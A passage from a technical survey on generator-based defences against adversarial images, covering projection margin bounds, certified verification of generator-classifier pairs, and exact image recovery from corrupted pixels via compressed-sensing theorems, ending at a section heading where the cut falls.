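Jalal and colleagues call the basic scheme invert-and-classify. It combines a generator G, a classifier C and a rejection threshold. For an input x, it searches for a code z* as Defense-GAN does, but it always applies the alarm that is optional in Defense-GAN. If ‖G(z*) − x‖₂ reaches the threshold, the scheme rejects x as unnatural. Otherwise it outputs the label C(G(z*)). They set the threshold to η, the distance from G's range within which clean images should lie. If the search is exact, the scheme then accepts every clean image closer to the range than η. They introduce the scheme as a step towards their attack and do not recommend it as a defence.

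### Two bounds on how far the output can move

Let x be a clean image at distance η from the range, and let x′ be the attacked version, with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε. P(x) and P(x′) are their exact projections. Since P(x) is a range image within η + ε of x′, the nearest range image to x′ is no farther away than that. Travelling from P(x) to x, then to x′, then to P(x′) gives

‖P(x) − P(x′)‖₂ ≤ η + ε + (η + ε) = 2η + 2ε.

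Rejecting inputs that are more than η from the generator's range tightens the bound. If x′ passes this threshold, it lies within η of its projection P(x′), so the bound on the distance between P(x) and P(x′) falls from 2η + 2ε to 2η + ε. With η = 0.5 and ε = 1.5, it falls from 4 to 2.5.

A drawback of the smaller bound is that an attacker who only wants the system to refuse an image may succeed with a tiny perturbation, because a slight change can move a clean image from just inside the threshold to outside it. The bound rules out wrong labels but not refusals, and it does so only if the classifier behaves well over the distance concerned.

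### The margin inside the range

Suppose C gives the same label to every range image within distance m of P(x). Exact projection then keeps the label of x under any perturbation with 2η + 2ε < m, which means

ε < m/2 − η.

With rejection, the defence avoids a wrong label if ε < m − 2η. For m = 5 and η = 0.5, the limit on ε is 4 with rejection and 2 without it.

The defender can also apply this argument to the received image. Let d be the image's distance to the range and m the margin around its projection. Every image within m/2 − d of the received image gets the same label, including the clean image if the attacker's limit is smaller than m/2 − d. An exact search would give d, so the defender does not need to know η for the unseen clean image. The defender still does not know m, so the certificate is conditional on it.

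The factor of two is unavoidable in general. Suppose the range consists of two points on a line, 0 and 2, with different labels. A clean input at 0 projects to 0, but an attacker who moves it by 1.01 moves its projection by 2. If the clean input is at 0.3, a perturbation of just over 0.7 is enough to change the projection, which matches m/2 − η with m = 2 and η = 0.3.

A continuous generator whose codes form a connected set cannot have a range of two separate points, but it can have a horseshoe-shaped range, which has the same weakness. If an image on one arm is pushed just past the middle of the gap, it projects onto the other arm. Projection onto a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points, never increases the distance between two images.

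Whether projection helps depends on the undefended classifier. In the two-point example, projection moves the point where the label switches to 1. This greatly increases the tolerance of a classifier that originally switched at 0.1, but cuts the tolerance of one that switched at 1.9 by almost half.

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved the same relation for clean images that lie exactly in the generator's range. If the nearest differently labelled image in the range is at distance r, a classifier that first projects its input exactly onto the range withstands any perturbation shorter than r/2. Their proof works for any norm, including ℓ∞, as long as the projection minimises distance in that norm.

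They also measured both kinds of robustness for ordinary classifiers, using a GAN with a code of 100 numbers. The table gives the 25th percentile of the distances, as a percentage of a typical image's length. The last column is half the in-range distance, which is what the theorem would give after exact projection. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Classifier | Nearest label change in the range | Nearest label change anywhere | Implied by exact projection |
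|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet | 3.3% | 0.39% | 1.65% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 3.1% | 1.1% | 1.55% |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 1.55% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.48% | 0.023% | 0.24% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% | 0.30% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.83% | 0.20% | 0.42% |

Projection would help the weakest networks most. It would increase VGG's tolerance about tenfold, but ResNet-101's tolerance on SVHN by only 10%. These figures are estimates, because the distances were found by an attack algorithm and a better algorithm might find shorter distances. They also assume η = 0 and an exact search.

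For Defense-GAN on MNIST, Athalye and colleagues found misclassified images in the generator's range at an average distance of 2.1 from clean digits. For a digit at that distance, the formula guarantees robustness to changes of at most 1.05, even with no representation error. Fooling the undefended classifier took an average change of 1.45. Projection may do better than its guarantee, but the triangle inequality alone gives no reason to prefer it to the undefended classifier in this case.

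The shape of the range makes large margins harder to obtain. In *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (2019), Jang, Jha and Jha consider data that fall into separate pieces, such as one per class. They prove that a continuous generator cannot reproduce this structure if its codes come from a mixture of fewer Gaussians than there are pieces. Such a generator must also produce images that are very unlikely under the real distribution. The theorem requires the classes to be far enough apart relative to the noise in the data.

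A typical GAN draws its codes from one Gaussian, while MNIST has ten digits. If the sets of images for different digits are disconnected, such a generator must also produce images between them that are not proper digits, and the classifier has to switch labels somewhere among these. A digit near these in-between images may have almost no margin, even though one far from them can still have a good margin.

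### When the search stops short

Suppose the search returns a range image whose distance from the input exceeds the true minimum by up to s. The output for the attacked image lies within 2η + 2ε + s of P(x), and the safe perturbation size falls to m/2 − η − s/2. Scarlett and colleagues describe a similar effect in a theorem about reconstructing images from partial measurements, where an error in the minimisation adds twice its size to the bound. They warn that guaranteeing a small error may be very difficult.

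The rejection threshold removes part of this problem. If the measured distance between each input and the image returned for it is below η, the two returned images lie within 2η + ε of each other, whatever random starting codes the search used and whether or not it found the nearest images. A poor search instead causes the defence to reject clean images. The margin must hold around the image returned for the clean input, even if that image is not the nearest one.

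### Random noise and chosen perturbations

Random noise is far less damaging than the bounds above allow. Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks*, proved how much of it a search over the range can remove. They start with a clean image G(z₀), add Gaussian noise with a typical length of σ, and run gradient descent on the squared error. Before each step, their algorithm replaces z with −z if that gives a smaller error, because the search might otherwise get stuck near a negative multiple of the correct code. After enough steps, the recovered code ẑ satisfies, with high probability,

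‖G(ẑ) − G(z₀)‖₂² ≲ σ²k/n.

The symbol ≲ hides a factor that grows logarithmically with the layer sizes and polynomially with the number of layers. Apart from that factor, the length of the error is √(k/n) times the length of the noise. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The clean image lies in the generator's range. A small representation error adds an error in proportion.
- The noise is Gaussian and not too large compared with the latent code.
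- The generator is a fully connected network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and no constant terms.
- Its weights are independent Gaussian draws.
- Each layer is sufficiently wider than the one before.

No trained generator fits this description. The required widening includes a factor of the number of layers to the 180th power, which is about 10⁵⁴ for two layers, before unspecified constants. Heckel and colleagues call their bounds highly conservative, and their simulations support this, since a random network with layers of 50, 500 and 1,500 units already showed the predicted relation between noise and error.

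Another result covers autoencoders without assuming random weights, but it requires 32k·log(2n₁n₂…n_d) ≤ n, where k is the code length, n₁ to n_d are the decoder's layer sizes, and n is the output dimension. For a code of ten numbers, a hidden layer of 400 units and 784 output pixels, the left side is about 4,270, while n is 784. The result therefore does not apply to a network of that size on MNIST.

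Trained decoders nevertheless behaved much as the first theorem predicts. On MNIST digits, the squared error grew in proportion to the squared length of the noise. Measured by squared error, a decoder with a ten-number code removed noise about twice as well as one with a twenty-number code, but it reproduced clean digits less accurately. Shortening the code therefore removes more random noise but raises η.

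By contrast, exact projection removes none of a perturbation that leads from one image in the generator's range to another. The strongest noise in the MNIST tests had σ² = 6, a length of about 2.4. With k = 10, the √(k/n) rate would reduce this to about 0.3, ignoring constants. A perturbation of the same length between two images in the range would remain at 2.4. Where the range folds back on itself, a perturbation of that length can move the output by up to 4.9.

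A guarantee that covers every perturbation therefore cannot include the factor √(k/n). Scarlett and colleagues present a theorem for arbitrary noise with an error term of three times the noise length. Good performance on noisy images is weak evidence of good performance under attack.

### Searching for the worst pair

Jalal and colleagues turn the 2η + ε bound into an optimisation problem. They look for two codes whose images are close together but receive very different classifier outputs:

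maximise 𝓛(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))) over z and z′, subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖₂ ≤ 2η + ε.

Here C returns its scores for all classes, the loss 𝓛 measures how much two sets of scores differ, and V* is the largest value of 𝓛 under the constraint. For any clean image within η of the range and any attacked version of it that passes the threshold, the two search outputs lie in the range and satisfy the constraint, so their scores differ by at most V*.

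Jalal and colleagues call the search overpowered because it gives the attacker more freedom than a real attack would. The attacker can choose both images, and neither has to resemble a real photograph. The search also covers the worst outcome of an inexact projection. A proof that V* is small would therefore be a strong result.

Gradient search provides no such proof. A certificate requires an upper bound on V*, but the loss of any pair the search finds is only a lower bound. Even if one search fails, a better one might find a pair with a larger loss.

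Because the range is connected, a classifier that assigns more than one label on it always gives different labels to some nearly identical images, however it was trained. Even an exact, small V* could therefore show that scores change gradually across the boundary, but not that labels never change. Certifying the label of a particular image requires fixing the first code at the image's projection and proving that no second code within the margin has another label.

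### What training on the pairs achieved

The CelebA experiments used a gender classifier and a separate GAN. The constraint limited the squared distance between the two images to 2.46, or an ℓ2 distance of about 1.57. The optimisation enforced this limit only approximately, so Jalal and colleagues counted pairs as valid up to an average squared difference of 0.0005 per colour value, or an ℓ2 distance of about 2.5.

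Before training, 93% of the pairs were valid, and the classifier gave the two images different labels in 57% of them. Jalal and colleagues then trained the classifier on its usual task, with an added penalty for differences between its predictions for the two images in each pair the search found. When they repeated the search, all pairs were valid and 22% had different labels. The average KL divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities for the two images differ, fell from 2.47 to 0.08. Some pairs still had different labels, but the classifier was much less confident near the boundary.

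These percentages are for C on generated images. When Jalal and colleagues passed the original pairs through the complete scheme, including the search, no pair produced different labels. They attribute this to imperfect projection. But a table in the same paper lists the complete scheme's accuracy under the pair search as 0% before training and 90% afterwards. These results are hard to reconcile unless the table scores the classifier directly on the generated images.

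Projection also lowered the original classifier's accuracy on clean faces from 97% to 84%, and training on the pairs raised accuracy with projection to 90%. Under PGD at the larger of two tested strengths, accuracy with projection rose from 62% to 75%. This is weak evidence of robustness because projection blocks the gradient that PGD normally follows.

For MNIST, Jalal and colleagues used the pairs to improve a classifier that works without projection. They started with a network trained on PGD examples. Then, in each of about ten rounds, they took one small training step on 50 pairs, followed by five passes of PGD training. They call this the Robust Manifold Defense. The comparison includes TRADES, a training method that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack.

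| PGD attack on MNIST test images | PGD training | TRADES | Robust Manifold Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 size 1.5, 40 steps | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| ℓ2 size 1.5, 100 steps | 89.87% | 91.82% | 96.25% |
| ℓ2 size 2.5, 40 steps | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |
| ℓ2 size 2.5, 100 steps | 75.90% | 68.86% | 95.16% |

Their explanation is that PGD training eventually reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but stalls at about 90% on test images. The generated pairs expose the network to mistakes away from the training set. Too many pairs hurt the classifier, which could end up guessing at random because it had adapted to quirks of the generator.

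Jalal and colleagues argue that protecting all range pairs within 2η + 2ε is enough to protect real images. This follows from the triangle inequality only if the system classifies each image's projection. Without projection, C labels x itself, and the argument does not rule out C treating x differently from the nearby range image P(x).

The small drop from 96.26% to 95.21% is also surprising, since the other two classifiers lost 14 and 22 points over the same increase in perturbation size. It could reflect real robustness, but gradient masking would produce the same pattern. All the attacks in the table are versions of PGD. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) found that, for other MNIST classifiers under ℓ2 attacks, PGD with 10,000 restarts overstated robust accuracy by an average of 10 points, and by up to 50, compared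 with the strongest attack tested. The 96.26% should be tested against stronger and more varied attacks before it is counted as an advance.

In *MAD-VAE*, Morlock and Wang (2020) later re-examined the latent-space attack that had reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%. They ran it against their own reproduction of Defense-VAE, which trains an encoder and decoder to turn attacked images into clean ones, and accuracy fell to 33.5%. Three variants designed to separate the classes better had beaten plain Defense-VAE on most standard attacks, but they did worse against this one, at 27% to 33%.

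Morlock and Wang object that the attack can turn a digit into a recognisable example of another class, and they show one such image at an ℓ2 distance of 3.82 from the original. If a 4 becomes a convincing 9, a classifier that labels it 9 has not obviously made a mistake. They could not say how often this happened, so the true failure rate under the attack is uncertain. The objection is weaker at a distance of 1.5, but it shows why no useful margin can extend indefinitely.

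### A ceiling for every classifier

The margin also has an upper limit that better training cannot remove. Fawzi and colleagues consider images G(z) whose codes come from a standard Gaussian distribution. They assume that G is smooth, in the sense that moving a code by a distance a moves the image by at most La. If no label covers more than half of the generated images, then for any classifier whatsoever

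Pr[r(x) ≤ t] ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−t²/(2L²)),

where r(x) is the distance from x to the nearest generated image with a different label.

If t = 2L, the square root is about 1.253 and the exponential is about 0.135, so the probability is at least 0.83. If each code has 100 numbers and images are scaled to the same average length as their codes, a typical image has a length of almost 10. With L = 1, at least 83% of generated images have a differently labelled neighbour within distance 2, about a fifth of that length. For those images m is at most 2, so the formula m/2 − η cannot guarantee more than 1.

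The proof uses the fact that, among all regions of a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution of codes with the same probability, a region with a flat boundary gains the least probability when widened by a distance t. Even a flat boundary through the centre lies within distance 2 of about 95% of codes, because a code's distance from it depends on only one coordinate, which rarely exceeds 2 in size. A smooth generator maps nearby codes to nearby images.

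The new label may be correct, since the neighbour may truly belong to another class. The theorem also applies to human judgement, and Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people withstand all small changes, then a smooth generator with a very long code cannot accurately model natural images. The result extends to generators that only approximate the data. The bound on average robustness then grows by the Wasserstein distance between the generated and real distributions, which is roughly the average distance one must move the generated images to match the real ones.

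Current classifiers are much less robust than the theorem allows. For a quarter of images, the theorem limits robustness to 36% of a typical image's ℓ2 norm on SVHN and 10% on CIFAR-10. The measured in-range distances in the earlier table are only 3.1% to 3.3% on SVHN and 0.48% to 0.83% on CIFAR-10. Part of this gap may come from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness. For changes measured in the latent code, where that estimate isn't used, the limit on SVHN was only about two and a half times the measured distance.

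### Verifying the generator and classifier together

Certifying the margin condition requires a proof that C(G(z)) gives the same label for every code z with ‖G(z) − P(x)‖₂ ≤ m. Existing verifiers usually start from a region of codes, such as a small box around z*, which may exclude distant codes that generate almost the same image. A proven lower bound on the distance between images would solve this problem. If any two images are at least a times as far apart as their codes, for some a > 0, then verifying a ball of radius ρ around z* gives a margin of aρ. The constant L is not enough because it only gives an upper bound on the distance between images.

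*Verification of deep probabilistic models* (2018) argues that for models with Gaussian codes, worst-case statements over the full latent space are likely to be meaningless or trivial, because some codes produce garbage. It instead proposes guarantees that hold with high probability over the codes.

In *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Fijalkow and Gupta defined a similar property. A classifier passes if, for a stated share of random codes, every code within a small distance also generates an image that the classifier labels correctly. Estimating that share to within about one percentage point takes 10,000 codes, and checking one code took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes on a medium-sized network. At a minute each, 10,000 checks would take about a week, so they searched for counterexamples instead and found them in less than a minute. They also asked five people to judge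 100 generated digits, and four of the images were unrecognisable or misidentified.

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, verified much larger networks by restricting the codes to a straight line between two points. Their decoder and classifier for CelebA faces together had almost 100,000 units. Their method follows the line through each layer, splits it wherever a ReLU unit bends it, and covers groups of short pieces with boxes to save memory. The bounds are sound because the boxes contain every point on the pieces they cover, though they may also include extra points.

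In one test, the line ran from a face to its mirror image, which made the head appear to turn. The method proved that, in the worst case, 32 of 40 attributes kept their labels at every point on the line. Faster methods based on convex sets proved nothing, because a convex set containing two faces also contains their pixel-by-pixel average. But the line is only a one-dimensional slice of a code space with 32 or 64 dimensions, while a margin covers all of those dimensions at once.

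Recent work has made the regions wider, usually with smaller networks or shorter codes. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) joins a decoder to a driving controller and checks convex regions of the latent space, with a two-dimensional example. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses generative models to describe realistic changes to an image. Its verifier handles only classifiers smaller than popular networks such as ResNet, and its guarantees depend on how accurately the generator models those changes.

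*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) avoids the size limit by applying randomized smoothing to C(G(z)), adding Gaussian noise to the latent code z and certifying the majority label. This works for a standard ResNet. The certified radius is a distance between codes, and the inputs are generated images whose codes are already known, whereas a projection defence has to find the code from pixels supplied by an attacker.

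## Exact recovery of an image when a few pixels are corrupted

The ℓ2 bounds for projection cover very few pixels when an attacker changes each one by a large amount. For a digit at the average distance that Athalye and colleagues measured on MNIST, exact projection has a guarantee only for perturbations up to an ℓ2 size of about 1.05. This allows an attacker to flip one pixel from black to white, but not two.

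A defence against an attacker who corrupts only a few pixels can search for the generated image that matches the input in as many pixels as possible, rather than the one that minimises the length of the difference. Under certain conditions, this search recovers the clean image exactly, no matter how much the corrupted pixels were changed. The theorems behind this result come from compressed sensing, which studies how to reconstruct a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries.

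### Recovery from few measurements

Suppose an instrument records m numbers about an image x of n pixels, y = Ax + v, where A is a known matrix with m rows and v is noise. If m is smaller than n, infinitely many images fit the measurements, so reconstruction needs an assumption about x. The traditional assumption is that x is sparse, with only a few nonzero coefficients in some fixed basis. In *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) assumed instead that x lies near the range of a trained generator G. They ran gradient descent on ‖AG(z) − y‖₂² over the code z and returned the image G(z). For the same accuracy, they needed five to ten times fewer measurements than Lasso, a standard method for sparse signals.

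The approach can only work if clearly different images in the range produce clearly different measurements. Bora and colleagues call their version of this requirement the set-restricted eigenvalue condition. A matrix A satisfies it, with constants γ > 0 and δ ≥ 0, if

‖A(x₁ − x₂)‖₂ ≥ γ‖x₁ − x₂‖₂ − δ

for every pair of images x₁ and x₂ in the range. They proved that a random Gaussian matrix satisfies the condition with high probability for a ReLU generator with d layers once m is of the order of kd log n. For a three-layer generator with k = 20 and n = 784, that expression is about 400, before an unstated constant.

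Recovery then follows from the triangle inequality. Let x lie in the range, and let the search stop at an image x̂ whose measurement error exceeds the minimum by at most s. Then Ax is within ‖v‖₂ of y and Ax̂ is within ‖v‖₂ + s of y, so the condition gives

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ (2‖v‖₂ + s + δ)/γ.

If A is the identity, so that every pixel is observed, then γ = 1 and δ = 0, and an exact search again gives the 2ε bound for projection. For images outside the generator's range, the theorem for ReLU generators bounds the error by 6η + 3‖v‖₂ + 2s, where η is the representation error. Scarlett and colleagues point out that such results use only simple properties of the generator and do not account for how well training worked.

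The noise term is a weakness when errors are large. For example, the generator G(z) = (z, z, z, z, z) turns a one-number code into five equal pixels. Suppose the clean image is 0.2 at every pixel and an attacker changes one pixel to 1. Minimising squared error returns the mean of the five pixels, 0.36. Minimising the sum of absolute errors returns the median, 0.2, and minimising the number of mismatched pixels returns the most common value, also 0.2. If pixel values had no upper limit, the attacker could raise the mean by any amount by changing one pixel, but the median and the most common value would stay at 0.2.

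A generator also makes this kind of failure hard to notice. The reconstruction always lies in the generator's range, so it can look like a realistic digit or face even when it is badly wrong.

### When counting mismatches recovers the code

*Outlier Detection using Generative Models with Theoretical Performance Guarantees* (Yi, Le and colleagues, 2018) studies measurements y = Mx + e, where M is the measurement matrix and e has at most l nonzero entries of any size. Its ideal search chooses the code z that minimises ‖MG(z) − y‖₀, the number of entries in which MG(z) and y differ.

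Let the clean image be G(z₀). The search recovers z₀ for every error e with at most l nonzero entries if and only if MG(z) differs from MG(z₀) in at least 2l + 1 entries for every other code z. This is the paper's first theorem, which is credited to earlier work on detecting bad data in power networks.

The condition is sufficient because it ensures that the correct code has the fewest mismatches with y. The correct code has at most l mismatches, since its output can differ from y only at the corrupted entries. Any other code's output differs from the correct output in at least 2l + 1 entries, and the attacker can remove at most l of these differences, which leaves at least l + 1 mismatches with y.

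For the other direction, suppose the output MG(z) of some code z differs from the correct code's output in only 2l entries. The attacker overwrites l of those entries with the values from MG(z). Both codes then have l mismatches, so the search cannot distinguish the correct one. If the outputs differ in fewer than 2l entries, z can have fewer mismatches than the correct code, and the search then returns z.

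This half of the proof also gives an attack. The attacker looks for an image G(z) in the generator's range that belongs to another class and differs from the clean image in as few pixels as possible, then copies half of the differing pixels from G(z) into the clean image. The attack needs no gradient through the defence's search. A better search can't prevent it either, because the same corrupted image y would result if G(z) had been the clean image and the attacker had altered the other half of those pixels.

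### How many pixels a random generator can lose

The remaining step is to bound how many pixels two generated images must differ in. Yi and colleagues first do this for a linear generator, a network without activation functions, whose weights are independent Gaussian draws. Such a network is a single matrix W, so G(z) − G(z₀) = W(z − z₀). Each pixel in which the two images agree gives one linear equation in the k entries of z − z₀. With probability 1, every k rows of W are linearly independent, so k such equations imply that the two codes are equal. Images generated from different codes therefore differ in all but at most k − 1 pixels.

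The 2018 paper gives the resulting limit as

l ≤ (n − 1 − k)/2.

For an image of 784 pixels, this limit allows 381 corrupted pixels with k = 20 and 341 with k = 100, close to half the image in both cases. The limit could be one pixel higher in each case, because two images that differ in at least n − k + 1 pixels satisfy the 2l + 1 condition up to l = (n − k)/2.

The formula contains a slip, however. The theorem concerns m measurements, and its proof treats M as one more random layer of the generator. The proof then requires every m − (2l + 1) rows of the combined matrix to have rank k, which is possible only if l ≤ (m − 1 − k)/2. With 100 measurements and k = 20, the correct limit is 39 errors, but the printed formula would allow 381. Yi, Gao and colleagues (2023) use m in a revision under the same title.

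The pixel counts of 381 and 341 still hold for a defence that uses the whole image, because M is then the identity and m = n. They don't apply to a defence that first takes random measurements. A random matrix mixes all the pixels, so changing one pixel alters essentially every measurement, and the error is no longer sparse.

Activation functions make the limit on corrupted pixels harder to prove. A leaky ReLU keeps positive values and multiplies negative ones by a constant h between 0 and 1, so the difference between two outputs is the difference between their inputs times some factor between h and 1. The 2018 paper absorbs these factors into the weight matrices and concludes that the limit for linear generators still applies. But the factors depend on the weights and on the two latent codes being compared, so the rescaled matrices are not independent Gaussian draws. A rank property that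 holds with probability 1 for one fixed set of factors need not hold for all of the infinitely many possible sets at once.

The 2023 revision fixes the argument by replacing k with the width of the last hidden layer. For a decoder with layers of 20, 500, 500 and 784 units, the limit drops from 381 to 141.

A more careful count recovers most of the loss. A leaky ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions of code space, so the last hidden layer's outputs lie on finitely many flat pieces of dimension at most k. The differences between points on any two pieces span at most 2k + 1 dimensions. Because the last layer's weights are random, two different codes can then agree in at most 2k pixels. Exact recovery is therefore possible with l ≤ (n − 2k − 1)/2 corrupted pixels, or up to 371 for this decoder.

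With an ordinary ReLU the factor can be zero, and the rank argument then fails, as Yi and colleagues acknowledge. In a one-layer ReLU generator without constant terms, for example, doubling the code z doubles the positive pixels and leaves the zeros unchanged. About half the pixels of a typical image are zero, so G(z) and G(2z) differ in only about 392 of 784 pixels. No method can therefore recover every code exactly when more than roughly 195 pixels are corrupted.

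### From counting to a practical search

Minimising the number of mismatches is NP-hard in general. For a linear generator with a short code, a faster method is to pick k pixels at random, solve for the code that matches them, and check how many other pixels agree. With k = 20 and 29 corrupted pixels out of 784, about 47% of such picks contain no corrupted pixel. With 381 corrupted pixels, only about one in 760,000 does. For a trained non-linear generator, finding a code that matches the chosen pixels is itself hard.

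Yi and colleagues instead minimise ‖MG(z) − y‖₁, the sum of the absolute errors, as in the median example. Let D = MG(z) − MG(z₀) be the difference between a wrong output and the correct one. Recovery succeeds for every error on at most l entries if and only if, for every wrong code z, the l largest absolute values in D add up to less than the rest combined. Otherwise, an attacker could copy those l entries from the wrong output, which would then fit y at least as well as the correct one.

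This condition can be much stricter than the one based on counting differing pixels. Suppose two images differ by 1 in ten pixels and by 0.01 in another 500. They differ in 510 pixels, so counting mismatches can tell them apart even when 254 pixels are corrupted. Their absolute differences total 15, and the eight largest make up more than half of that, so minimising absolute error tolerates only seven corrupted pixels.

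The 2018 paper did not show that any multi-layer generator meets the ℓ1 condition. The 2023 revision proves that multi-layer generators with random weights meet it when every pixel is observed. For leaky ReLU generators in which each layer is wider than the last by a fixed factor, it proves that the search corrects errors on some constant fraction of the pixels, simultaneously for all codes and all errors. For ordinary ReLU generators, the theorem covers only one code, fixed before the random weights are drawn, and requires each layer to be much wider than the one before.

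Neither theorem gives a value for the constant fraction. In the linear case, a short calculation shows that it cannot exceed about 24%, because the entries of D are Gaussian for any fixed pair of codes, and the largest 24% of a large Gaussian sample account for half the sum of its absolute values. For a 784-pixel image, that is about 187 corrupted pixels, half the limit from the counting argument. The revised work by Yi, Gao and colleagues appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* in May 2025.

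The absolute value has no derivative at zero, and plain gradient descent on the ℓ1 error gave poor reconstructions. One remedy is to run gradient descent on the square of the ℓ1 error, which has the same minimiser and worked well in practice. The other is the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard minimisation into easier steps. It introduces a vector w to hold the mismatch MG(z) − y, a vector λ that accumulates any disagreement between the two, and a penalty strength β. Each round has four steps:

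1. Replace G near the current code with its linear approximation, using the derivative of the network.
2. Choose the next code so that the linearised MG(z) comes as close as possible to y + w − λ/β. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution.
3. Compute MG(z) − y + λ/β with the new code and the true generator. Move every entry towards zero by 1/β, and set entries smaller than that to zero. The result is the new w, whose nonzero entries mark the suspected corruptions.
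4. Add β(MG(z) − w − y) to λ.

The recovery theorems describe the true minimiser, which either method may miss.

### Tests with random outliers

The experiments used two generators from Bora and colleagues. One was the decoder of a variational autoencoder for MNIST, with layers of 20, 500, 500 and 784 units. The other was a convolutional GAN for CelebA faces, which turns codes of 100 numbers into images of 12,288 values. Even the leaky ReLU theorem, as stated, does not cover the MNIST decoder, because the decoder's middle layer does not widen.

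Yi and colleagues measured each image with a random Gaussian matrix, added slight noise to every measurement, and added outliers with values between 5,000 and 10,000 at random positions. With three outliers, both ℓ1 methods reconstructed digits from 100 measurements and faces from 500. Least squares failed with either generator, even with many more measurements, and so did Lasso. On MNIST, the error of the ℓ1 methods stopped falling after about 100 measurements, which they attribute to the limits of the autoencoder.

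The next test varied the number of outliers from 5 to 50. To bring the MNIST error below 0.08 per pixel, the ℓ1 methods needed at least 25 measurements with 5 outliers and about three times as many with 50 outliers. This threshold is lenient, since an all-black image would have an error of roughly 0.1.

The outliers in these tests were milder than the worst case covered by the theorem. With k = 20, the theorem allows at most 2 errors in 25 measurements and 27 in 75, but the tests had 5 and 50. An attacker who controls 50 of 75 measurements can copy all 50 from a different digit, which then matches two thirds of the data. Random outliers do not match any digit, so 25 clean measurements can be enough to determine a code of 20 numbers.

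A simple cut-off would also have removed the outliers, because every outlier was at least 5,000, while a clean measurement of an MNIST image has a typical size of at most 28. The tests show that ℓ1 recovery works with faulty sensors where least squares fails. They do not measure robust accuracy, because they involved no classifier and no adaptive attacker.

### Other ways to resist outliers

Median-of-means recovery is another way to avoid relying on every measurement. It divides the measurements into batches and compares two candidate codes by their average squared error on each batch. The better code is the one favoured by the median of these comparisons, and the method searches for a code that no other code beats by much. If l measurements are corrupt, at most l batches contain one, so with more than 2l batches the clean ones form a majority. The method also works under heavy-tailed noise,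 in which very large errors are rare but not negligible, because a few such errors can ruin the overall average but seldom most of the batch averages.

Batching suits random measurements better than raw pixels, because each random measurement depends on the whole image, while a pixel shows only one point of it. Tolerating 30 corrupted pixels would take at least 61 batches of about 13 pixels each. Many of those pixels would come from the black border around a digit and could not distinguish one candidate image from another.

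Another approach models the corruption as well as the image. *Deep generative demixing* (2020) models the signal with one smooth generator and the corruption with a second. *Uniform Recovery Guarantees for Quantized Corrupted Sensing Using Structured or Generative Priors* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends this to measurements that an instrument rounds to a coarse grid after adding known random offsets. If the generators' input codes have k and k′ numbers, the number of measurements needed for an error of μ grows in proportion to (k + k′)/μ², apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as many measurements.

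Their guarantee is uniform: one random draw of the measurement matrix works for every image and every corruption of the assumed kind. A non-uniform guarantee covers only an image and a corruption fixed before the draw. This matters for security because an attacker chooses the corruption after seeing the deployed system. However, the uniform guarantee still requires the corruption to lie in the range of a second generator, and an attacker who can change any pixels to any values has no reason to stay within that range.

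### What changes with a trained generator

The figure of 381 pixels cannot hold for a generator that draws realistic digits. In a typical MNIST image, only about 150 pixels, a fifth of the total, are not black. Two such images differ in at most about 300 pixels, so an attacker who may change 300 pixels can turn one into the other, and no method can guarantee to tell them apart after 150 corruptions.

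The proof for random weights avoids this problem because all of a random generator's pixels vary, and any 20 of them determine the code. Training on digits removes this property. In a linear generator fitted to MNIST, a corner pixel that is black in every training image has a row of zeros in W. Any 20 rows that include it have rank at most 19, so the independence assumption fails. If a generator leaves a four-pixel border permanently black, only 400 pixels can differ between images. Even if all the other pixels had random weights, the limit would be 189 corrupted pixels instead of 381.

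Real images are also only near the generator's range, and an exact count of mismatches handles small errors badly. In the example with five equal pixels, if the clean values are instead 0.19, 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23, each value occurs once, so five codes tie for the fewest mismatches. Changing one pixel to match another then decides the result.

The damage can be much larger when some pixels depend only weakly on the code. For example, a generator G might map a one-number code z to 784 pixels, with value 0.01z in two faint pixels and z in the other 782. The clean code is 0.5. A perturbation raises the two faint pixels by 1/255 and shifts each of the others by a different amount of at most 1/255. A code of about 0.892 then matches both faint pixels exactly, while no other code matches more than one pixel. The search therefore returns this code, which changes 782 pixels from 0.5 to about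 0.892. The perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.11, but it moves the output by about 11. Saving an image as an 8-bit file introduces small errors of this kind without any attacker.

The ℓ1 search stays within 1/255 of the correct code in this example, and a slightly stronger version of its condition makes it stable in general. Suppose that, for every wrong code, the differences on any l pixels add up to at most q times those on the other pixels, with q < 1. Let the input be G(z₀) + e + v, where e changes at most l pixels and v is a small error everywhere, including any representation error. Because the search result ẑ has no larger ℓ1 error than z₀, the differences outside the corrupted pixels can exceed those inside by at most 2‖v‖₁. It follows that

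‖G(ẑ) − G(z₀)‖₁ ≤ 2‖v‖₁(1 + q)/(1 − q).

With q = 1/2, the multiplier is 6. A shift of 1/255 in all 784 pixels has an ℓ1 size of about 3.1, so the output can move by at most about 18.4, which is equivalent to fully flipping 18 pixels. The guarantee covers a mixture of a few large changes and many tiny ones, but it may be too loose to stop the label from changing. It also requires a value of q that holds for every code of the trained generator.

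### From recovering the image to keeping the label

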